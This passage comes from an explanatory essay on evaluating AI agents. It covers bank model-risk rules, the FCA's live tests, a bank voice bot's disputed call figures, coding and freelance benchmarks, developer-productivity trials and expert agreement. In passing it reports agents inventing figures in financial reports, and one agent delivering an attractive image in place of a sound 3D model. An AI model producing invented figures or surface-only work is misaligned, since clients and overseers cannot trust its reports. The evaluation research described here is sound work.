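On 17 April 2026 the two regulators, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is less demanding. In 2011 the regulators wanted banks to review every model at least once a year, but the timing now depends on the model. They also judge validation by its rigour rather than by where the validators sit in the organisation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, adds that supervisors will not criticise a bank for not following the guidance.

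A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose controls for them under their own risk-management practices. American Banker (2026) published a complaint that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns about agents by themselves. The exclusion removed agents from the one validation standard that large US banks shared, but it is understandable, since rules written for loan models could have forced banks to run tests that mean little for an agent.

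The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. Following an executive order, the agency uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law calls artificial intelligence, so the title doesn't refer to superhuman systems. The OCC suggests that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

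Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" approves each action before the agent takes it, which corresponds to level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. A person "on the loop" watches the agent work and can step in. The framework also covers monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. None of this is enforceable, so each bank still has to set its own limit on wrong payments.

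### Where agents strain the old scheme

A loan model is a fixed function, so raising a given applicant's income by 1% changes the score by the same amount every time. An agent may give different answers to identical requests, so a tester who changes the input has to separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation. If an agent grants a fee refund in 7 of 10 runs, and in 5 of 10 after the tester rewords the request, the difference could easily be due to chance. The tester would need about 90 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 70% to 50%.

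The bank may not control when the agent changes, either. Most banks rent a language model from a vendor, which can update it between one validation and the next. For adjusted models, SR 11-7 suggests running the old and new versions side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. For a loan model, this requires only old applications. With an agent, old records are enough only until the new version acts differently. If the old version asked a customer for a transaction date and the new one asks for the merchant's name, the records don't contain the customer's reply. From that point on, the bank needs either a small live trial or a simulated customer, which has the weaknesses that simulated patients showed in the UK medical study.

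Agents also take many steps, and a correct result can hide a bad step. An agent might refund the right amount to the right person after opening another customer's account by mistake. This would pass outcomes analysis despite the privacy breach, so validators have to examine the steps the agent took and the permissions that made the mistake possible. They should also check charges and refunds, since errors in these were the most common breach in the Princeton team's airline tests.

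The hardest problem is that an agent's actions alter the data later used to judge it. Suppose a fraud agent reviews 100,000 card payments and blocks 1,000, of which 400 are fraudulent. Of the 99,000 it allows, 100 are fraudulent. The bank will learn about most of those 100 because customers complain. It will learn much less about the 600 honest payments the agent blocked, since many customers pay another way. If the bank then labels all 1,000 blocked payments as fraud and trains the next version on them, it trains that version to block similar honest payments.

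Lenders have long had a version of this problem, because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. An agent makes it worse by acting faster and in more places. One remedy is for the bank to let through a small random sample of low-value suspicious payments, cover any losses, and record what happens. Without that sample, the bank can't estimate how often the agent is wrong when it blocks a payment.

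### Live tests under supervision in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs an AI Live Testing service that lets firms try AI systems in real market conditions with help from the regulator and its technical partner, Advai. The service followed a consultation that drew 67 responses, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025). It is for firms ready to use a system, and the FCA runs a separate "Supercharged Sandbox" for those still experimenting. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, describes the aim as getting past "POC paralysis", in which projects stall at the proof-of-concept stage.

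Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* lists the first group of participants, and Retail Banker International (2026) lists the second.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds, Palindrome, UBS |
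| Uses | Resolving debts, financial advice, spending and saving decisions, complaints handling | Investment guidance, credit score information, payments made by agents, money-laundering and identity checks |

The second cohort's trials involve real customers. The applications included small language models and systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, as well as agents. Of the uses in the table, payments made by agents probably need the closest monitoring, because a wrong payment is harder to undo than bad guidance that a customer hasn't yet followed.

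The FCA examines how a firm governs and evaluates the system, and how the firm monitors it once customers are using it. The FCA also offers each firm tailored support and uses what it learns to shape its future approach. This makes it partly an adviser to the projects it is watching. Effective challenge would be stronger if people who had not helped to design a trial also judged its results.

The FCA (2026) promised a report on good and poor practice when it announced the second cohort, and the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October. It draws on ordinary supervision and conversations with industry as well as the live tests, so it is more a guide to practice than an evaluation of the service. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents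 in financial services. The evaluation of the live tests is due in the first quarter of 2027, after the second cohort has finished.

Utah released agreement rates for its prescription agent after five months, while the pilot was still running. The FCA is waiting for complete results, which lowers the risk of publishing a lucky early figure, but other banks have to release their own agents without that evidence in the meantime. The results will also come from firms that volunteered and that the regulator selected, and these firms may be more careful than the average bank.

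Even a supervised trial needs a comparison group to measure a tool's effect. A bank testing a debt-resolution tool, for example, could offer it to a random half of eligible customers and compare how many in each half keep to their repayment plans. An Australian bank made a staffing decision without such a comparison and had to reverse it within weeks.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot to handle some calls to its customer service line. In late July, the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs and said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

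The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the employees, who could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. It said its assessment of the 45 roles "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant.

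The bank's explanation covers the jobs but not the bot. The bank didn't withdraw the figure of 2,000 calls, and neither side appears to have published the weekly data that would show whether the figure was right.

Both accounts of the calls could have been true. A before-and-after count measures

change in calls = effect of the bot + change in demand from everything else

If customers made 3,000 more calls a week in July than in May and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer. Or the bot may have achieved nothing, and demand may have fallen by 2,000 calls a week for some other reason, then recovered. The call count can't distinguish these cases. It was particularly unreliable at that time of year because the Australian financial year ends on 30 June, when many people need bank records for their tax returns.

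A fall in calls answered by staff could also include failures, because customers who give up on the bot and hang up don't reach staff on that call, though they may call again the next day.

Even if the bot did take 2,000 calls a week from staff, that number is hard to reconcile with 45 jobs. It comes to about 44 calls per person per week, or nine per working day. If each employee was full-time and spent 25 hours a week on the phone, the calls would have had to average 34 minutes each to fill that time. Bots usually take short, simple requests, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but the reduction in calls it published looks far too small to explain them.

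SR 11-7's warning about users fits this case well, although the guidance would not have applied to an Australian bank's phone line. The managers who counted the calls had a reason to accept a favourable number. The union had the opposite interest, so it wasn't an independent challenger either. Its evidence was still valuable because phone staff know when a team leader has to start taking calls, which a count of calls diverted by the bot doesn't include.

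### A test that could have settled it

The bank could have randomly assigned half of its customers to reach the bot when they phoned and the rest to reach staff as before. It should have assigned customers rather than calls, because customers the bot fails will often ring again, and the second call has to count against the bot. The main outcome would have been the staff time each customer used in the 14 days after the first call, including time spent on branch visits and online chats. The bank should also have counted complaints, wrong transactions and problems still unresolved after 14 days, and reported them separately for older customers and those in financial difficulty.

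Such a test needn't be large. The number of customers required in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of staff time per customer and d is the smallest saving worth detecting. If σ is 10 minutes and d is half a minute, n is about 6,300. A bank with millions of customers could probably enrol that many within days, though it would be wise to continue for two or three months to include the end of the financial year and a change in interest rates.

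Before the test, the bank would decide how much time the bot had to save. Forty-five people at 25 hours a week provide 1,125 hours of phone time. If 40,000 customers call each week, the bot must save about 1.7 minutes per customer to replace them. The lower end of the confidence interval for the time saved must be above that figure, because the bank could otherwise cut jobs on the basis of a lucky average. The bank also needs a forecast of demand, because it would still need all 45 people if the bot saved 1.7 minutes per customer but calls were about to rise by a fifth.

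In this test, both groups wait in the same queue for staff, so if the bot works, customers who never use it will wait less too. Comparing waiting times between the groups would then miss most of the benefit. To measure waiting and overtime, the bank could switch the bot on and off for everyone in randomly chosen weeks. That gives far fewer data points, one per week instead of one for each of thousands of customers, so a clear answer would take longer.

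### Auditing the steps behind a financial answer

Call counts and repayment rates are outcomes. When an agent researches a company or recommends a trade, the outcome may take years to appear, as the track-record calculation showed, so an evaluator has to examine the work itself.

*FinResearchBench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that write financial research reports, using 70 questions of seven common types, such as analysing a stock or recapping the day's market. A model judge built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet breaks each report into a "logic tree" of arguments and supporting evidence, then checks whether each argument follows from the points below it in the tree. Google's Gemini research agent scored highest, at 76.60 out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 74.14. In a second comparison, on the topics of 20 professional reports, the human experts scored 81.43, higher than the three best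 agents.

The tree comes from the finished report, however, and not from the agent's trajectory. An invented profit figure can sit in it as evidence and properly support the argument above. Some of the scoring rules also reward volume. The score for information density is

0.7 × min(100, 2 × (N − 5)) + 0.3 × (percentage of nodes that are evidence)

where N is the number of nodes in the tree (for trees of at least five). A report with 55 nodes, half of them evidence, would score 85 on this measure even if every figure in it were false. Sun and colleagues also work for companies behind one of the agents they ranked, Cashcat Pro, and took the types of question from that product's users.

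In *Standard Benchmarks Fail*, Zichen Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy and returns give a false impression of safety because these measures miss invented facts, out-of-date data and vulnerability to manipulated prompts. They propose judging an agent at three levels: the model, the workflow and the system around it. Their audit of six agents on three financial tasks found weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks had missed. With so few agents and tasks, the audit is better evidence that such faults exist than of how often they would occur in a bank.

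*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools that a fuller audit would need. A model judge that only reads an answer tends to reward length and plausibility. An agent judge can also rerun a calculation, query a database or search for the original document. It could check each figure in a financial report against the tool call that returned it. If no call returned the figure and no calculation produced it, the agent that wrote the report probably invented it. If a call did return it, the judge can check the figure's date.

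Someone who knows the business has to set the age limit for the data an agent uses. A share price from this morning is too old for placing an order but fine for a quarterly review. Last year's accounts are acceptable until the company publishes new ones, which may happen only an hour before the agent reads the old ones. A stale figure may happen to be correct, so an audit of final answers would miss the agent's habit of using old data, which will eventually cause a loss.

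The judge makes mistakes too, and when faults are rare, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose 2% of trajectories contain a stale figure, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It would raise 67 alarms in 1,000 trajectories, of which 18 would be real. Staff could check all 67 in a day or two instead of reading all 1,000 trajectories. They would also have to read a random sample of the other 933, because the judge would have missed a stale figure in two of them.

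## Coding and freelance work: would the client accept it?

Software is easier to check than a financial report because a computer can run it. A programmer who fixes a bug usually writes unit tests, short programs that run the new code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. An evaluator can run the same tests on an agent's fix in seconds.

Tests only check what their author thought of, however. In open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve, maintainers decide which changes to accept. A contributor submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for something better. Maintainers have to work with the code for years, so they also care whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest. If an agent copies an existing function instead of reusing it, every test may pass, but someone may later fix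 a bug in one copy and forget the other.

### Passing tests and getting merged

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and found none that a maintainer could merge unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but none of the four included adequate tests of its own. METR estimated that each of the four would take 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the average time the original programmers had needed for a task. The estimates were rough, and the reviewers did not maintain either project.

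METR (2026) then asked four actual maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches (sets of changes to code) from five models released in 2024 and 2025. The patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, and all but 31 had passed its tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They weren't told who or what had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

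METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The correction assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they make both mistakes, the corrected scores are too high. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the models look worse.

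Some rejections were about style, but in others the patch had not fixed the problem or had broken other code. METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't produce acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, while a human contributor can read the maintainer's comments and try again.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the problems had increasingly leaked into models' training data and that some of the tests were faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark (0.276 × 0.594), so a model that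 had not seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%.

METR's maintainers found far fewer such errors. They checked patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and would have merged a patch for only one of those issues. But their standard was stricter, since a patch can work and still not be fit to merge.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

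### FrontierCode: the maintainer's standard as a scoring rule

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainer would merge the code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainer lists "blockers", which are faults that would stop a merge, and lesser criteria that affect only the quality score.

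The grading software runs hidden tests and the project's own formatting checks. It also runs the agent's tests on the original, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes both before and after the repair doesn't detect the bug. Another check looks for changes to files that the agent had no reason to touch. A model judge rates qualities such as readability. If a good solution fails only because it uses a different function name, another model adapts the tests.

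In one task, the agent must send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest to the screen. The maintainer had made this requirement a blocker, so the solution scored zero. In practice, a maintainer might have asked for a correction and received it a minute later.

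Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks than the previous version, 43% more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on this one, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between them grew from about 10 points to 28. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the highest score in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

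That 49.1% is not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. A solution that fails a blocker gets zero, and one that clears them all gets a weighted share of the available points, so

average score = pass rate × average score of passing solutions

If Fable 5.2's passing solutions averaged 80%, it passed about 61% of the time. Its pass rate can't have been below 49.1%.

The standard may also be stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found subtle faults in the originals. The software applies criteria that the maintainer wrote in advance, and no maintainer reads the agent's finished work, so a fault that nobody expected may be missed. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but this makes the criteria hard for outsiders to judge. Epoch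 AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page on the previous version, rates it "Not enough info".

### The Remote Labor Index

Most freelance work has no unit tests. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that clients paid professionals to do in fields such as architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000.

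The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver a finished product. Human evaluators compare the agent's product with the professional's version. Scale AI asks them whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement when three evaluators decide by majority vote.

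The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder reports 16.1% for the same model. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better scaffolds contributed to the early part of this rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the spending limit was reached.

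The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with a model judge. It tuned the judge on older agents, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%, and then applied it to two newer ones. The judge put the automation rate at 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, while human evaluators put them at 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. One reason for the inflated scores is that proper checking requires opening each file in professional software, which current agents do poorly. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to deliver an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Firms that use a model judge should therefore recheck it against human evaluators whenever they change the agent.

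An automation rate well below 100% can still be useful. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer if the result isn't good enough. The agent costs a, checking its work costs c, the freelancer charges F, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Trying the agent first saves money on average if

a + c + (1 − p) × F < F

or, more simply, a + c < p × F. The median project cost $200, according to Scale AI. At a success rate of 2.5%, the agent and the checking together had to cost less than $5. At 41.3%, they can cost up to about $83. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other models $50, so the agent's bill could still exceed the saving on a typical job. The calculation also ignores delays and assumes that the client can recognise bad work.

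### Does real work close the gap?

There is a fairly strong case that such benchmarks close the gap between test scores and usefulness. The projects are real, and the standard is close to the one a client would apply. The index tests whether agents can make a finished product from a clear brief, which is what many freelance clients want. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness. The scores may understate what agents can do, since the index doesn't let a client send work back for revision.

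Brand and Burnham point out that the benchmark's tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not mean that agents could take over whole digital professions. To be included, a project has to be packaged as a brief and a folder of files, which is hard to do for a job that depends on ten years of knowing the client. The benchmark also leaves out negotiation over price and scope, questions about an unclear brief, and clients who change their minds after seeing a draft. It ends at delivery, so it can't show whether a website still works six months later or whether anyone else can update it.

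The second view seems right to me as a description of current benchmarks, but the omissions don't all favour people.

An agent may answer a client's questions at midnight and revise a draft ten times if asked. A freelance platform could measure the net effect of using agents by randomly assigning half of consenting clients' jobs to an agent, then counting payments, revisions and complaints over the next six months.

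### Do developers save time?

Benchmarks like these also leave out the time people spend instructing an agent and correcting its work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured this in a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers defined the tasks beforehand, so using AI could not make them look more productive just because it led to longer code or work split into smaller pieces.

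Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The table includes results from a follow-up by METR (2026), which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Negative numbers mean AI saved time.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
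| Economists' forecast for the first trial | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured in the follow-up, 10 original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured in the follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the follow-up results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

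Withholding a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other eight. AI saves 18% of the time across all ten, but if the developer withholds those two, the trial will show no saving.

Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, which made the time spent on each task hard to record. METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the results and found an overall time saving of about 6%, rising to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

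The 19% slowdown applies to experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, so it is poor evidence about the far more capable agents of late 2026. METR's options for a better trial include higher pay, shorter experiments, fixed tasks and assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout.

### Why people misjudge their own gains

The developers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time will probably remain a useful lesson for evaluators even if the slowdown disappears. The developers reported the measured times themselves, although most also recorded their screens. People can record reasonably well how long a task took, but to estimate the time saved, they have to guess how long the same task would have taken without AI. They may also mistake less effort for less time, since an hour of watching an agent work can feel shorter than an hour of typing. Clinicians who used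 AI-drafted replies similarly reported a lower workload, although their inbox time had not changed significantly.

Surveys of current users have the same weakness. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, from VibecodedThis, reproduces a METR chart from early 2026 in which technical workers estimate that AI makes their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. They may be right, but the developers in the first trial were also confident and were wrong about the direction of the effect.

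An employer can avoid some of METR's difficulties because it assigns work to its staff instead of recruiting volunteers. It could randomly choose which teams get a new agent first and compare how many of each team's changes pass review and are still in use three months later. It should also ask developers whether they like the agent, since that affects whether they stay in the job, but it shouldn't use their answers to calculate the time saved.

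## What domain experts supply, and how far their judgement can be trusted

The developers in METR's first trial knew their own projects well, yet they were wrong about whether AI had saved them time. Evaluators still need experts, such as pharmacists or accountants, to tell them which outcome to measure, how to grade the work, what a request leaves out and how much worse one error is than another. But experts disagree with each other, defer to the agent they are checking and sometimes work for its maker, so evaluators have to test the experts' judgement too.

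### What experts contribute

Even the choice of outcome can be controversial. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* argues that process measures should come first in kidney medicine, with patients' outcomes used only to confirm them. Outcomes such as the decline of kidney function take a long time to appear and depend on much besides the agent. On this view, an agent that improves the process hasn't failed just because patients show no short-term benefit.

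That is reasonable for a disease that progresses over years. But by this rule AI Consult would have passed because of its better notes, even though patients in Kenya did not measurably benefit. A process measure is a safe substitute only where earlier research has shown that improving it helps patients. Evaluators should also choose the main outcome before they see any results, or they can pick whichever measure looks better.

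Experts also write the grading criteria. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, *PLOS Medicine*, July 2026) proposes grading the whole course of an agent's decisions on clinical reasoning, safety and use of resources. Suppose two agents correctly diagnose appendicitis. One asks about symptoms, then orders a blood test and then an ultrasound scan. The other orders a CT scan at once, without asking whether the patient is pregnant. A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis gives both full marks. Under the proposal, the second agent would lose marks for an unsafe step and perhaps for an unnecessary scan.

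Doctors can often treat the same patient well in several ways, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues propose that panels of clinicians define a range of acceptable practice instead of one right answer. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* similarly argues that a different decision isn't automatically an error if the reasoning is safe, based on evidence and suited to the patient. The range is hard to set because it must be narrow enough to fail careless agents but wide enough to pass good ones that follow another hospital's habits. The *PLOS Medicine* proposal has not yet been tested, and its authors expect such benchmarks to be expensive.

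Unstated requirements are the hardest for an outsider to supply. When Lu and colleagues collected tasks from companies for AlphaEval, one partner said it needed to convert Word documents to JSON, a common format for structured data. In meetings, they learned that the agent had to identify the phases of a clinical trial, extract the rules that trigger each step, match them to fields in a form and check that the result obeyed the trial's constraints. An evaluator who took the request literally would have tested file conversion. Several companies also raised their standards as agents improved, so an agent's score can fall while its work stays the same.

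Finally, experts decide how much worse one error is than another, and that number can determine what an agent does. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested tools that screen patients' text messages for signs of danger. The designers of one tool made the penalty for a missed hazard 25 times the penalty for a false alarm. If a message has a probability p of describing a hazard, and correct decisions cost nothing, the tool should flag it whenever

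25 × p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above 1/26, or 3.8%. About 8.2% of the messages described a hazard, so the tool should flag any message it knows nothing about. In the test it flagged 91% of all messages and caught 154 of 165 hazards. With a tenfold penalty the threshold would have been 9.1%, and the same tool would by default have left a message alone.

### Expertise is local

The messages came from 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio who were on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each of the 2,000 messages and decided whether it described a hazard, such as worsening drug use or a problem in pregnancy. Basu and colleagues also ran the tools on 41 scenarios written by physicians. The table shows the share of hazards that three general models caught, with and without eight similar, already graded messages as examples.

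| Model | Scripted | Real | Scripted, with examples | Real, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 29.7% | 100% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 32.1% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 1.8% | 74.1% | 2.4% |

The examples made two of the three models worse on real messages, but an evaluator who had only the scripted cases would have concluded that the examples solved the problem.

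The researchers attribute this to how these patients write, including their slang, abbreviations and unstated context. Their figures support only part of that explanation. The real messages contained slang far more often than the scripts (59.1% against 19.5%) and were written at a lower reading level, but they had fewer abbreviations and fewer unstated references. Another possible explanation is that the scripted cases were closer to textbook cases. Either way, the physicians who wrote the scripts didn't know how these patients would describe an emergency, though they knew what one looks like to a doctor.

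The researchers decided before the test that, to work without a physician, a tool had to catch at least 80% of hazards and correctly pass at least 80% of harmless messages. No tool or combination of tools met this standard, and the best balanced single tool scored about 59% on each measure. Two arrangements caught enough hazards if clinicians reviewed every flagged message, but neither would save them much work. One caught 85.5% of hazards and sent clinicians 729 of every 1,000 messages, while the other caught 93.9% and sent them 878. Picking 878 of every 1,000 messages at random would catch about 88% of hazards, so the second arrangement is only about six percentage points better than chance.

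These results are also specific to the patients studied. Children made up 8.5% of the patients under 65, compared with 47.8% in Medicaid nationally, and the patients visited emergency departments about four times as often as the average adult on Medicaid. A paediatric clinic would need to test the tools on its own messages.

### How often experts agree

One hiring task in AlphaEval asked the agent to pick six of 24 applicants, and the answer key was the company's actual interview list. No agent scored above 38.91 out of 100 on the hiring tasks. Some of that shortfall may be due to the recruiters' judgement, since another recruiter might have invited different people. To find out, an evaluator needs a second expert to judge the same cases.

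The share of cases on which two experts agree can be misleading, because they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert had given the same number of approvals as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

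Suppose two pharmacists each review the same 100 prescription renewals. Both approve 90, both reject one, and they disagree on nine. Their raw agreement is 91%. But one pharmacist approved 94 renewals in all and the other 95, so chance alone would produce

pₑ = 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.896

κ = (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) ≈ 0.13

The pharmacists agreed on only one of the ten renewals that at least one of them rejected, and a safety evaluation is mostly about those ten cases.

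Kappa has the opposite weakness, because a few disagreements can push it close to zero when nearly all cases are alike, even if both reviewers are careful. Evaluators should therefore publish the counts as well. Many medical benchmarks use macro-F1 instead. For each label, F1 is twice the number of cases in which both reviewers gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two reviewers gave it. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the labels, and *LiveMedBench* (2026) explains that this stops the more common label from dominating the score. The pharmacists' F1 is 0.95 for approvals and 0.18 for rejections, so their macro-F1 is 0.57.

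HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, includes physicians' judgements of whether an AI's response met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, and kappa is a little below 0.4. Two physicians working on a Japanese version, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51.

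Other professionals do not agree with each other much better. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced practitioners compared unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison. Pairs of graders agreed 70.8% of the time, with a tie called by only one of them counting as half an agreement. A grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure. The two experts who graded AlphaEval reports agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.69.

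The three physicians in the Medicaid study agreed unusually closely, with a kappa of 0.82 (in a version for more than two raters). They all came from one clinical network, though, and colleagues may share habits that raise their agreement without making them right more often. Danger isn't always easy to recognise, since HealthBench's physicians split on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, more than on the average case.

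Differences between individual physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench judgements, so replacing harsh or lenient graders would do little. Missing information matters more, since the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving graders the missing facts can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

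### Anchoring, conflicts of interest and adjudication

Experts who see the agent's answer first may accept it without forming their own view. This is called anchoring, and it is one of the doubts about Utah's reviewers. An evaluator can measure it by hiding the agent's answer from a random half of the reviewers. If reviewers approve 95% of renewals when they see the agent's recommendation and 88% when they don't, seeing it raises the approval rate by seven percentage points.

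Blinding, or hiding the source of the work or other people's verdicts, removes much of this problem, but it is often incomplete. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues left such clues in place because removing them would have changed the work. Evaluators can at least ask graders to guess the source, as the Boston team did, and report how often the guesses were right.

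Blinding doesn't remove every conflict of interest. The Medicaid physicians reviewed messages as part of their salaried work for the network. They couldn't see the tools' predictions, so they couldn't favour one tool over another. But a physician who doesn't want more alerts could still be too reluctant to call something a hazard, which would affect every tool's score. A comparison with outside physicians' grades on a random sample of the same messages would reveal such a bias.

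When experts disagree, someone has to settle the label. Basu and colleagues used a majority vote and then a senior physician. Three reviewers always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, so the senior physician mattered mainly for the type of hazard and the recommended action. On the Kenyan panel, a third physician decided. Adjudication provides a single answer key but hides how close each decision was, so evaluators should keep the original votes and check whether their conclusions hold for the unanimous cases alone.

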